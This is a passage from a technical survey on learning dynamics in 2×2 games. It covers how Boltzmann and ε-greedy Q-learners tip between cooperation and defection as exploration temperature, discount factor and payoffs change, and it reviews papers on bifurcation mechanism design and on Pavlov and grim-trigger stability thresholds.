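(Agents with the same temperature cannot rest at different policies in this game, because each cooperates more when the other does.) No formula gives x in terms of T, but the reverse is easy:

T = (2.5x − 1.5) / ln[x/(1 − x)]

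Below x = 1/2, the numerator and denominator are both negative, so T is positive. It rises steadily from 0 at full defection and grows without limit as x approaches 1/2, so there is exactly one defecting equilibrium at every temperature. Between 1/2 and 0.6, T would have to be negative, so there is no equilibrium. Above 0.6, T is positive but falls to zero as x approaches 0.6 or 1, so it has a maximum in between. T is 0.295 at x = 0.7, 0.361 at x = 0.8, 0.341 at x = 0.9 and 0.212 at x = 0.99. Setting the slope to zero gives T = 2.5x(1 − x), which puts the maximum at x ≈ 0.824 and T ≈ 0.363. At any higher temperature, there is no cooperative equilibrium.

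Below the maximum, each temperature has two equilibria on the cooperative side. At T = 0.341, for example, the equilibria are at 75% and 90% cooperation. The eigenvalues are −T + 2.5x(1 − x) and −T − 2.5x(1 − x), so an equilibrium is stable if 2.5x(1 − x) is less than T. This expression equals 0.469 at 75% and 0.225 at 90%, so the equilibrium at 75% is unstable and the one at 90% is stable. The two equilibria merge in a saddle-node bifurcation at T ≈ 0.363, where one eigenvalue reaches zero.

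The table shows how two agents that start out cooperating behave as a designer slowly raises the temperature to 0.5 and then lowers it again. It omits the random switching between the two states that sampling noise can cause.

| Temperature | Cooperation on the way up | Payoff | Cooperation on the way down | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.3% | 2.97 | 0.06% | 1.50 |
| 0.30 | 94.8% | 2.80 | 0.7% | 1.49 |
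| 0.36 | 85.2% | 2.46 | 1.7% | 1.48 |
| 0.37 | 1.9% | 1.48 | 1.9% | 1.48 |
| 0.50 | 6.4% | 1.45 | 6.4% | 1.45 |

At the threshold, cooperation drops from about 82% to about 2%. Lowering the temperature again doesn't bring cooperation back. The agents defect more consistently, and their payoff falls from close to 3 at the start to close to 1.5 at the end.

The drop takes time, especially just above the threshold, where the cooperation level predicted by the equation changes slowly as it passes the place where the equilibrium used to be. With α = 0.01, agents that start at 99% cooperation need about 3,200 rounds to fall to 12% at T = 0.37, but only about 1,100 rounds at T = 0.45. An experimenter who stopped the run at T = 0.37 after 1,500 rounds would still see about 80% cooperation and would place the threshold too high.

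The threshold also depends on how much an agent loses by cooperating alone. It is 0.5 when the payoff for mutual defection is 1, 0.363 when that payoff is 1.5, and 0.321 when that payoff is 2.

ε-greedy agents tip at a different point. Under Geng and colleagues' condition, mutual cooperation is locally stable when cooperation has the higher expected payoff against a partner who cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2. In this stag hunt, that means 1 − ε/2 > 0.6, so cooperation survives until ε = 0.8. ε-greedy agents can therefore stay in the cooperative state while cooperating only slightly more than 60% of the time, whereas Boltzmann agents leave it when their cooperation rate falls to 82%. This is because an ε-greedy agent explores at the same rate however far ahead its preferred action is, while a Boltzmann agent cooperates less as cooperation's lead shrinks, which reduces its partner's lead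 and makes the partner cooperate less too.

### A prisoner's dilemma that doesn't

The same procedure gives a very different result for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The advantage of cooperating is now −(1 + x), so a symmetric QRE satisfies

T ln[x/(1 − x)] = −(1 + x)

As x increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they are equal at exactly one value of x. This solution is x ≈ 0.03 at T = 0.3, 0.10 at T = 0.5, 0.227 at T = 1 and 0.34 at T = 2, and it approaches one half as T grows. As the temperature T falls, cooperation declines smoothly towards zero, without a jump.

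Here exploration increases cooperation. The agents never prefer to cooperate and do so only because their choices are partly random. Their payoff also rises, from 1 at very low temperatures to 1.63 at T = 1, and approaches 2.25 as they become equally likely to cooperate or defect.

Giving the agents different temperatures does not change this conclusion. Kianercy and Galstyan find a single, globally stable fixed point for any pair of positive temperatures in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 2. If an experimenter sees Boltzmann learners in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma collapse abruptly as exploration changes, the cause must be something this equation omits.

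One such omission is an environment that changes in response to the agents' actions. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection in the prosperous state leads to a degraded one, where both agents earn nothing. In that game, moderate exploration helps cooperation recover after a collapse, but too much undermines it.

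### Which two-action games can tip

Agents can jump from one equilibrium to another as a parameter changes slowly only if there are at least two competing attractors. The stag hunt has two at low temperatures, while the one-shot prisoner's dilemma never has more than one. Kianercy and Galstyan classify all two-agent, two-action games by the number of fixed points that Boltzmann Q-learning can have, excluding the pure policies, which are always unstable.

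| Type of game | Example | Fixed points if both agents have the same T | Fixed points if their temperatures differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent gains by matching, the other by differing | Matching pennies | One | One |
| At least one agent has an action that is always better | Prisoner's dilemma | One | One, or up to three in some games over a limited range |
| Both gain by matching (coordination) | Stag hunt | Three at low T, one at high T | Three when both temperatures are low, one when both are high |
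| Both gain by differing (anti-coordination) | Snowdrift | Three at low T, one at high T | Three when both temperatures are low, one when both are high |

When there are three fixed points, the middle one is unstable and the other two are stable. For symmetric coordination games, Kianercy and Galstyan also find the boundary between having one fixed point and having three. If the advantage of cooperating is kx − m, three fixed points require k/T > 4, with m/T inside a band that narrows to a single point, the cusp, at k/T = 4 and m/T = 2. In the stag hunt above, k is 2.5, so an analyst can rule out a second stable state at any temperature above 0.625 without solving for the fixed points.

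They also find which equilibrium survives at high temperatures. In most coordination games it is the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium where both agents play the action that earns more on average against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. In the stag hunt with a payoff of 1.5 for mutual defection, cooperating with such a partner earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 1.75, so defection is risk-dominant. Equal probabilities are the right test because very high exploration makes every agent choose this way. As the temperature falls, each agent starts to favour the action that earns more against a nearly random partner, which pushes the other agent in the same direction.

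Two attractors can also appear without a jump in cooperation. In the snowdrift game with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, both agents cooperate about 42% of the time at the threshold, T ≈ 0.73. As the temperature falls below that value, one agent gradually cooperates more and the other less, until one always cooperates and the other always defects. This is the continuous pitchfork bifurcation that Kianercy and Galstyan find in anti-coordination games with a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Which agent ends up exploiting the other depends on chance.

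Counting the game's equilibria isn't a reliable way to find how many stable states the learners have, either. Kianercy and Galstyan show that in some games with a single Nash equilibrium (a pair of policies from which neither agent gains by deviating alone), learners with different temperatures still have two stable states. For example, suppose that action A pays agent 1 more than action B, by 1.1 if agent 2 chooses A and by 0.1 if agent 2 chooses B. Agent 2 barely explores, and prefers A only if agent 1 chooses A more than 80% of the time.

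If agent 2 chooses A, agent 1's advantage of 1.1 keeps it above 80% while its temperature is below 0.79. If agent 2 chooses B, the advantage is only 0.1, and agent 1 stays below 80% while its temperature is above 0.07. Between those temperatures, both outcomes are stable. Agent 2 switches to B when agent 1's temperature rises past 0.79 and switches back only when it drops below 0.07, so unlike in the stag hunt, reducing exploration far enough reverses the switch.

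Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) reach a similar classification for a broader family of discrete-time learning rules in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*. They calculate how strongly the payoffs favor coordination and how strongly one action dominates, then compare the two quantities. These are 6.25 and 0.25 for the stag hunt above, and 1 and 9 for the prisoner's dilemma. When agents respond strongly to payoffs, games like the stag hunt have several stable fixed points and games like the prisoner's dilemma have one. The two classifications disagree about matching pennies, where Pangallo and colleagues find that agents who adapt quickly can cycle or behave chaotically, whereas Kianercy and Galstyan's continuous-time equation always converges.

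### What exploration can gain or lose

Leonardos and Piliouras extend the convergence result to weighted potential games, which can have more than two agents and two actions. In these games, a single function called the potential applies to all agents. When an agent switches action, its payoff changes by a fixed multiple of the change in the potential. All two-agent, two-action coordination games are weighted potential games. For the stag hunt, a suitable potential is 1 at mutual cooperation, 1.5 at mutual defection and 0 when the agents choose differently. If one agent abandons mutual cooperation, its payoff and the potential both drop by 1.

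Boltzmann learning provably always climbs a modified potential, which is the original potential plus the sum of each agent's temperature times the entropy of its policy. The modified potential can't rise forever, and it stops rising only at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). The agents therefore converge to a connected set of QRE instead of cycling, regardless of how many there are or how much their temperatures differ.

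Tipping corresponds to a change in the shape of this landscape. The stag hunt has two peaks at low temperatures. As T rises, entropy flattens the cooperative peak until it disappears at T = 0.363, and the remaining peak moves towards an even mix. When T falls, the cooperative peak reappears, but the agents are already on the other one. The agents earn half as much at the defecting peak, but it is higher because the potential measures what an agent would lose by switching alone, not what the agents earn together.

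The loss caused by exploration can be arbitrarily large. Leonardos and Piliouras construct a stag hunt in which the payoffs are 2M for mutual cooperation, 2M − 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The advantage of cooperating is 3x − 2, where x is the probability that the other agent cooperates. This doesn't depend on M, so the threshold is always T ≈ 0.32, but crossing it reduces the agents' payoff by a factor of M. Exploration has the opposite effect when they raise the payoff for cooperating alone to 1.5. Cooperation then becomes risk-dominant, and a period of exploration raises the payoff of agents stuck in defection from 2 to 2M.

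"Unbounded" here describes the loss across a family of games, since the payoffs in any one game limit the possible loss in that game. A forecaster can't tell from a threshold alone how much is at stake, because two systems with the same tipping point can differ a thousandfold in the harm done by crossing it.

Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that, in any game, each agent's regret stays below a constant, provided that payoffs include the value of exploration. Regret is an agent's total shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight, taking the other agents' behaviour as given. Once a partner defects, defecting is the best reply, so two agents can lose half their income without much regret.

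In larger games, strong exploration removes the effect of the starting point, but it doesn't always lead to the best outcome. Leonardos and Piliouras simulated a two-agent potential game with ten actions each, from 100 starting points. When both agents explored intensely and then stopped, every run ended at the best outcome, with a potential of 10. When one of them explored less, every run ended at 9.561, including those that started next to the best outcome. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) also finds that large games have a single fixed point above a critical exploration rate, which rises with the number of players and with how closely their payoffs agree.

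### Why the order of exploration matters

So far, the two agents have mostly explored at the same temperature. If their temperatures differ, the diagram of equilibria becomes a surface above a plane whose axes are the two agents' temperatures. According to Leonardos and Piliouras, the important property of this surface is whether it is connected.

In the stag hunt, the cooperative equilibria form a separate sheet from the defecting ones, because no equilibrium has either agent cooperating between 50% and 60% of the time. The cooperative sheet ends at a single curve of saddle-node bifurcations. Agents that cross this curve move to the defecting sheet, and changing the temperatures alone can't bring them back.

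Exploration by one agent can tip both into defection. If agent 2 barely explores, it keeps cooperating as long as agent 1 cooperates more than 60% of the time. Agent 1's cooperation rate falls to that level at a temperature of 1/ln 1.5, or about 2.47. That is almost seven times the threshold for two agents exploring together, but passing it has the same permanent effect.

The surface is connected when the agents disagree about which equilibrium is better. In the Battle of the Sexes, two agents want to make the same choice but have different favourites. In Leonardos and Piliouras's version, the payoffs are 1.5 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2 if both choose the first option, 1 and 2 if both choose the second, and 0 for each if they disagree. Two curves of saddle-node bifurcations approach each other, which is consistent with their meeting at a cusp, and there are paths around the point where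 they would meet. In some of their runs, agent 1 follows the same exploration schedule but ends at different equilibria because agent 2's schedule differs.

The payoffs explain why timing has this effect. Suppose both agents start out exploring so much that they choose the two options almost equally often. If agent 1 stops exploring first, its partner is still choosing at random, so agent 1 settles on the first option, which it prefers. Agent 2 then adapts to that choice. If agent 2 stops first, both end up with the second option. The schedule alone therefore gives the agent that stops first its preferred outcome.

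In the stag hunt, the order in which the agents stop exploring makes no difference, because both favour defection against a random partner. The outcome depends on whether exploration ever crosses the threshold. Leonardos and Piliouras compare a schedule that starts with high exploration and reduces it to zero with one that starts low, rises to a peak and falls back to zero. Both lead to mutual defection from any starting point if exploration is strong enough. The first schedule resembles the common practice in reinforcement learning of gradually reducing exploration. In a stag hunt, this practice amounts to choosing the risk-dominant equilibrium, mutual defection. Agents that already cooperate keep cooperating only if their exploration stays below the threshold throughout.

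These results assume that the temperature changes slowly enough for the agents to keep up. Cooperation may survive a short burst of exploration. If agents that cooperate at T = 0.2 with α = 0.01 suddenly move to T = 0.5, the equation predicts that their scores for the two actions will become too close together after about 430 rounds. Cooperation recovers if the temperature returns to 0.2 before then and collapses otherwise. A forecast for a real training schedule therefore has to include the length of the exploratory phase as well as its peak temperature.

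### Steering a system through its tipping points

Someone who can predict a jump may also be able to trigger it deliberately. In *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010) proposed doing this with taxes. A flat tax scales down an agent's payoffs, which has the same effect as raising its temperature proportionally. In the stag hunt above, a tax of about 45% would be enough to end cooperation between agents with a temperature of 0.2, and abolishing the tax would not restore it.

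Wolpert and colleagues look for cases in which the effect is beneficial. In some games, a government can gradually impose taxes and then remove them, leaving both players better off than before and raising both payoffs at each small step. In others, one player loses at first and may demand compensation. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the steps and found that, from several starting points, letting the players adjust their own rates independently always did worse than letting them bargain or having a regulator decide. They also warn that a small disturbance can push players off a sheet if they are near its edge, and suggest that a society may do well to keep its distance from such edges, even if that lowers total payoffs.

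Yang, Piliouras and Basanta turn this idea into a procedure in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*. Their main example is a coordination game in which agents 1 and 2 receive payoffs of 10 and 2 if both choose the first action, 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The agents have exploration temperatures of 1 and 2 and are stuck at an equilibrium near the second outcome, where agent 1 chooses the first action only 5% of the time. A controller raises agent 1's temperature until that equilibrium disappears, at about 1.51, and then returns it to 1. Agent 1 now chooses the first action 99.7% of the time, and the agents' combined payoff has risen from about 7.5 to 8.7. If the controller also lowers agent 2's temperature to zero, the combined payoff reaches 12.

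The intervention is temporary, so it may cost less than paying the agents permanently. The controller also doesn't need to know where the agents start, because enough exploration leads them to the same place regardless. But agent 2's temperature must be above a critical value derived by Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, which is (4 − 2)/(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.44 in this game. Agent 2 then behaves randomly enough for agent 1 to follow its own preference as it cools. If agent 2's temperature is below the critical value, agent 1 follows agent 2's preference instead, and the same manoeuvre leads back to the worse equilibrium.

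The method therefore assumes a great deal about the controller:

- It knows both agents' payoffs and that both use Boltzmann Q-learning.
- It can set each agent's temperature separately.
- It can calculate the critical temperatures (the authors show how to find them by a simple numerical search).
- It can wait for the agents to settle after each change.

Small errors can make the plan fail. If agent 2's payoff for agreeing on the second action is 5 instead of 4, its critical temperature becomes 2.16. A controller who believed the payoff was 4 would leave agent 2's temperature at 2 and steer the system to the wrong equilibrium.

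The theorem also excludes the stag hunt with a payoff of 1.5 for mutual defection. No sequence of temperatures can move the agents from one equilibrium to the best one if both agents lose at least as much by unilaterally abandoning the first as by abandoning the best. In this stag hunt, an agent that deviates unilaterally loses 1.5 from mutual defection and only 1 from mutual cooperation, so exploration can't restore cooperation after destroying it.

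A controller that can also change the payoffs could pay a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 to any agent that cooperates against a defector. Cooperation then becomes risk-dominant, so raising the temperature and lowering it again brings the agents to cooperation. The controller can withdraw the subsidy once the temperature has fallen back below 0.363, but withdrawing it earlier would send the agents back to defection. Without the exploratory phase, the subsidy would have to be about 1.5 to move agents that rarely explore away from defection.

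A second procedure in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* is meant to reach outcomes better than any equilibrium of the game. In one example, the best equilibrium gives the agents a combined payoff of just over 1, while the best possible outcome gives them 2. Keeping one agent's choices close to random while the other barely explores yields about 1.5. Unlike the first procedure, this one works only while the controller maintains the unequal exploration.

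Later methods need less prior knowledge. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (2024) estimates the agents' learning rule from a short stretch of observed behaviour and then calculates incentives to steer them. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) considers a mediator who adds rewards in games such as the stag hunt without knowing how the agents learn. Both still require someone who can change the payoffs. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) drops that requirement and examines which states a single participant can bring about by choosing its own policy.

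## Thresholds for cooperation in repeated games and changing environments

Boltzmann learners in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma have a single attractor, so no change in exploration can make them jump to another. A cooperative attractor can exist alongside the defecting one if defecting now can reduce an agent's later rewards, because the other agent remembers the defection, the defector loses its good reputation, or a shared resource degrades. Whether the cooperative attractor exists depends mostly on the discount factor γ.

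A threshold in γ marks where a cooperative attractor exists. Whether agents that start out defecting ever reach that attractor depends on their initial scores, their learning rate and how much they explore, so the threshold alone is not enough to forecast it.

### Strategies with one round of memory

Suppose each agent observes what both agents did in the previous round. The state is then CC, CD, DC or DD, with the agent's own action first. A strategy assigns one preferred action to each state. If both agents follow the same strategy, it determines the long-run value of each action in each state. The strategy is a fixed point of learning if its preferred action has the highest value in every state. Otherwise, agents that learn the true values will switch to a different strategy.

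*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) lists three such fixed points: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov (also called win-stay, lose-shift).

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Fixed point when ε is small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | Yes, at any γ |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | If γ is high enough |
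| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | If γ is high enough |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | No |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | No |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | No |

Always defect is a fixed point because the partner defects whatever the agent does, so cooperating lowers the agent's payoff in that round and brings no later benefit. Always cooperate is not a fixed point, because the partner never punishes defection. Under grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation until both agents happen to cooperate in the same round. Under Pavlov, an agent cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. After a lone defection, both agents therefore defect once and then return to cooperation.

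Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is probably the best-known strategy for this game, but it is not among the fixed points. This is because a tit-for-tat partner responds only to the agent's last action. The agent cooperated last time in both CC and CD, so in both states the partner will cooperate next and the agent faces the same choice with the same consequences. The same action must therefore be best in both states, but tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation after CC and defection after CD. In a donation game, where cooperating costs an agent a fixed amount and gives its partner a larger benefit, Geng and colleagues show that the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate if γ exceeds cost/benefit and to always defect if γ is lower.

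Tit-for-tat can still appear during learning if agents choose among whole strategies instead of single actions. Geng and colleagues gave actor–critic learners 100 strategies to choose from, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects. The population started as an even mix, moved to always defect, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat. It ended up cycling among three strategies, with cooperation close to 100% throughout the cycle.

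### The discount factor that Pavlov needs

Suppose both agents play Pavlov and have just cooperated. An agent that keeps cooperating earns the reward for mutual cooperation in every round. If it defects once, it earns the temptation payoff, then the punishment payoff for mutual defection, and then the reward again in every later round. The two sequences differ only in the first two rounds, so cooperating is better if

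reward + γ × reward > temptation + γ × punishment

which is the same as

γ > (temptation − reward) / (reward − punishment)

After DD the partner also cooperates, so the comparison is the same. After CD or DC the partner defects, and the agent does better by defecting too, for any γ, because it earns more immediately and returns to mutual cooperation one round sooner.

In a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the reward is 2, the temptation is 3 and the punishment is 0. The bound is (3 − 2)/(2 − 0), so Pavlov is stable for γ above 1/2. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the bound is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. Pavlov is therefore never strictly stable in this version of the game, the most widely used one, because defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 one round later, and an agent that discounts the future at all gives the later loss less weight.

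Grim trigger has a lower bound because its punishment doesn't end after one round. When exploration is very rare, the condition is γ > (temptation − reward)/(temptation − punishment), which is 1/3 in the donation game and 1/2 with the standard payoffs. But exploration makes grim trigger fragile in a way that a zero-exploration calculation misses. Geng and colleagues give exact conditions for the donation game at any ε. Pavlov requires

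γ > cost / {(1 − ε) [(1 − ε) × benefit − cost]}

while grim trigger has both a lower and an upper limit on γ. The table applies their formulas to the game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

| Exploration rate ε | γ at which grim trigger is stable | γ at which Pavlov is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Above 0.33 | Above 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 to 0.995 | Above 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 to 0.97 | Above 0.65 |
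| 0.2 | 0.46 to 0.96 | Above 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 to 0.99 | None |

Grim trigger has an upper limit on γ because two agents stuck in mutual defection return to cooperation only if both cooperate in the same round. At ε = 0.1, the partner cooperates by accident in 5% of rounds. A sufficiently patient agent gains by cooperating repeatedly until such an accident occurs, so grim trigger is no longer stable. Raising γ can thus remove one cooperative attractor while leaving another in place. More exploration destabilizes Pavlov by causing more accidental mismatches, and above ε ≈ 0.23 no discount factor makes it stable in this game.

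### Reputation, degrading resources and groups

The same reasoning applies when defection has consequences through something other than a partner's memory. Geng and colleagues prove a general test for whether a strategy is stable under learning. One solves the linear equations for the value of each action when all agents follow the strategy, then checks whether the prescribed action is strictly best in every state. If it is, the strategy is stable under ε-greedy Q-learning, and under actor–critic learning in which the actor learns much more slowly than the critic. If another action is strictly better in any state, ε-greedy agents have no fixed point at which they prefer the strategy's actions.

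In their reputation model, agents meet a new partner each round. An agent that cooperates gets a good reputation and one that defects gets a bad one, a rule known as image scoring. Partners notice a bad reputation only some of the time. An agent that defects against a good partner saves the cost of cooperating, but risks losing the benefit in the next round if its new partner notices. Cooperation with good partners is therefore stable if

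γ × (probability that the partner notices) > cost / benefit

This result is limited because the agents learn only how to treat partners they regard as good, and the model requires them to defect against bad ones. Under image scoring, an agent that punishes a bad partner gets the same bad reputation as one that exploits a good partner. Geng and colleagues also tested the "leading eight", a set of social norms under which judgments depend on both agents' reputations and punishment can count as justified. With reliable information about reputations, all eight are stable if γ exceeds cost/benefit.

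A degrading resource needs neither memory nor reputation. Suppose two agents play a donation game in which the benefit is 5 while the resource is healthy and 2 while it is degraded, and cooperating always costs 1. Any defection leads to the degraded state in the next round, and mutual cooperation restores or preserves the healthy one. An agent that defects once saves 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperating in both states is stable if 3γ > 1, or γ > 1/3. In general,

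γ > cost / (benefit when healthy − benefit when degraded)

Unconditional cooperation is never a fixed point in the ordinary repeated game, but it is stable here because the environment punishes defection. The agents can also settle on cooperating only while the resource is healthy, provided γ > 1/5. This second strategy resembles grim trigger and, like it, stops being stable when γ is too high, which at ε = 0.01 means above about 0.985.

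Larger groups weaken the link between an agent's action and its consequences. In the group version, each cooperator pays a cost of 1 into a pool, which grows by a multiplier of 2.8 in the healthy state or 1.2 in the degraded state before the agents share it equally. The chance that a healthy resource degrades equals the fraction of agents who defect, and it recovers only if everyone cooperates. One defector among k agents therefore adds a chance of 1/k that the next round will be worth 1.6 less to each of them. In the healthy state, cooperating is better if

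k < 2.8 + 1.6γ

In the degraded state, one defection always prevents recovery, and the condition is 1 − 1.2/k < 1.6γ. A group of three needs γ above 0.375 to satisfy both conditions, and a group of four needs γ above 0.75. For a group of five, no discount factor is high enough. Five agents can still settle on a strategy of cooperating only while the resource is healthy, if γ exceeds 0.55 and exploration is very rare, but they have no incentive to restore the resource once it degrades.

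Geng and colleagues checked these predictions with 100 simulation runs per setting. The agents initially preferred defection in every state, and their exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01. They learned the Pavlov strategy in the repeated game, cooperation with good partners in the reputation game, and cooperation in both states of the resource game. In the group game, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common in larger groups.

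These simulations show that learners can reach the cooperative attractors, but they barely test where the thresholds lie. All of them used γ = 0.999, while the predicted thresholds in the three pairwise games are between 0.22 and 0.34. Testing a threshold would require varying γ across the predicted value and checking whether cooperation appears there. The high γ may explain why the agents learned Pavlov instead of grim trigger. With the simulated benefit of 5 and cost of 1, grim trigger is unstable above γ ≈ 0.985 at the final exploration rate.

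*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy for long-term collective action under risk of collapse* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) had already shown the importance of γ in a similar model, a public goods game in which defection risks an environmental collapse. If the collapse is severe enough, greater concern for the future (a higher γ) moves the game through the same three regimes as the two-agent resource model described earlier: defection dominates, then two outcomes are stable, then cooperation dominates. Under other conditions, even a high γ does not remove the dilemma.

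All of Geng and colleagues' simple formulas assume that agents rarely explore. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (Huang, Cao and Wang, 2020) derives a condition for cooperation at the opposite extreme, in groups of actor–critic learners whose past payoffs only slightly influence their choices, which corresponds to a very high temperature T. Learning produced more cooperation than two non-learning rules in weak dilemmas and less in strong ones. These agents maximise their average payoff per round, so the condition contains no discount factor and can't be checked against the thresholds above. Many practical exploration rates lie between the two extremes, where a forecaster has to solve the equations numerically.

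### From always defect to Pavlov

Always defect remains an attractor at any γ when exploration is rare, so agents that start there need some way to leave. Bertrand and colleagues prove that high initial scores can provide one. They study self-play, in which both agents share one table of scores, and first consider agents that never explore.

The simulations use payoffs of 3.6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 3.8 for defecting against a cooperator and 1.8 for cooperating alone. This is a donation game in which a cooperator gives up 0.2 to give the other player 1.8, with 2 added to every payoff. With a discount factor of γ = 0.6, permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9. The agents start by defecting in every state and then pass through three stages.

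| Stage | What the agents do | Which scores change | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect every round | Defecting after DD falls towards 5 | It drops below the score for cooperating after DD |
| Lose-shift | Alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Defecting after CC falls towards 6.5; cooperating after DD moves towards 7.5 | Defecting after CC drops below the score for cooperating after CC |
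| Pavlov | Cooperate every round | Cooperating after CC rises towards 9 | Nothing |

The agents never explore, so an action they have not tried keeps its initial score. They discover cooperation only if its initial score is high enough that the score for defection eventually falls below it. The theorem requires the initial score for cooperating after DD to be between 5 and 6.5. The initial score for cooperating after CC must be between 6.5 and 9, and also higher than the initial score for defecting after DD. If the score for cooperating after DD starts below 5, for example, the agents defect for ever.

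The length of each stage is proportional to 1/α. If α = 0.1 and the initial scores after DD are 8 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, the first stage lasts 27 rounds.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for the agents to reach Pavlov but not necessary, although violating any one of them prevents it in the example runs that Bertrand and colleagues present. They suggest that a designer who can't choose the scores directly could first train the agents while they act at random. In this game, such training produces scores of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state, so the score for cooperating after DD exceeds the theorem's limit of 6.5. Yet if the agents then stop exploring and learn with α = 0.1, they reach Pavlov in about ten rounds.

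A second theorem covers agents that explore. If ε and α are small enough, the agents reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability, in a time proportional to 1/α. This guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because lose-shift produces mutual cooperation only every other round. The proof shows that exploratory actions are probably too rare to disturb the three stages. It depends on a constant whose value the paper doesn't give, so it can't be used to calculate a critical exploration rate.

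Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of α and ε, all with optimistic initial scores. Cooperation was likely when both parameters were small and had disappeared at the highest exploration rate they tested, 0.2. They define the exploration rate as the probability of taking the lower-rated action, so 0.2 corresponds to ε = 0.4 in the convention used for the formulas above.

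The paper attributes the disappearance to Pavlov no longer being stable at this exploration rate, but its own equations show otherwise. With a benefit of 1.8, a cost of 0.2 and γ = 0.6, Pavlov remains a fixed point until ε ≈ 0.51. At ε = 0.4, it only requires γ above 0.38. The cooperative attractor therefore still exists, and the agents either fail to reach it or fail to stay there. A likely reason is that at least one agent takes its lower-rated action in 36% of rounds, which changes the optimistic scores that the three stages rely on. A forecaster who used only the stability condition would have wrongly predicted cooperation at this setting.

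Cooperation is easier to reach in self-play than with independent learners because agents that share a table switch strategies in the same round. If two agents with separate tables start from different scores, one may begin cooperating after mutual defection while the other still defects. The cooperator then earns 1.8 instead of 3.6, and the pair doesn't enter the alternation that leads to Pavlov. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs depend on self-play. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners keep changing strategies but play Pavlov most of the time, and they also report a deep Q-network that reached Pavlov in self-play.

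### Cooperation without memory

ε-greedy agents can also cooperate in a game with no states at all, because their scores can slide along the boundary where they rate both actions equally. Geng and colleagues calculate when this slide has a stable resting point in the donation game, assuming that the agents start with identical scores and update them after every round. The condition is

ε < 1 − √(cost/benefit)

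At the resting point, the agents cooperate with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × √{[(1 − ε)² × benefit − cost] / (benefit − cost)}

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the critical exploration rate is ε = 0.42. The agents cooperate 92% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 60% at ε = 0.4. As ε approaches the critical value, cooperation falls to 50%, and the stable resting point merges with an unstable one, as in a saddle-node bifurcation. Once ε passes the critical value, only mutual defection remains, and the agents cooperate 21% of the time, only because they explore. These agents therefore have a tipping point in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, although Boltzmann agents in the same game do not.

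The starting scores again determine which attractor the agents reach. When ε is very small, agents that initially prefer cooperation always reach the cooperative resting point. Agents that initially prefer defection also reach it if their score for cooperation starts above the long-run value of mutual defection. Otherwise they continue to defect.

Researchers disagree about whether this outcome counts as cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza call it "spontaneous collusion", which seems a fair name from the point of view of a customer facing two pricing algorithms. Bertrand and colleagues consider it an artefact of giving the agents no memory, because agents who can't observe past actions can't punish a defector, so nothing in their strategies makes cooperation worthwhile. Geng and colleagues similarly attribute it to too little exploration and biased estimates. The agents rarely try defection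 while they prefer cooperation, so their estimate of its payoff is out of date, and defection would always earn more.

The critics are right about the incentives, but all three papers agree that the equation has this resting point and that learning paths lead to it. The distinction matters for predicting the effects of interventions. An agent that knew the true values would defect against a memoryless cooperator, but it would keep cooperating with a Pavlov partner when γ is above the threshold. Making agents more short-sighted could remove Pavlov as an attractor, but it would not change the critical exploration rate for memoryless agents, which doesn't depend on γ. Updating both actions equally often would end memoryless cooperation but leave Pavlov's stability condition unchanged.

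### Predicted thresholds and measured cooperation

The map of cooperation over α and γ that Zheng and colleagues reproduce is a harder test than simulations at a single γ. The payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.2 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs and an exploration rate of 0.01, Pavlov should be stable for γ above about 0.2. The stability condition does not include the learning rate α, so the predicted boundary on the map is a straight line at constant γ.

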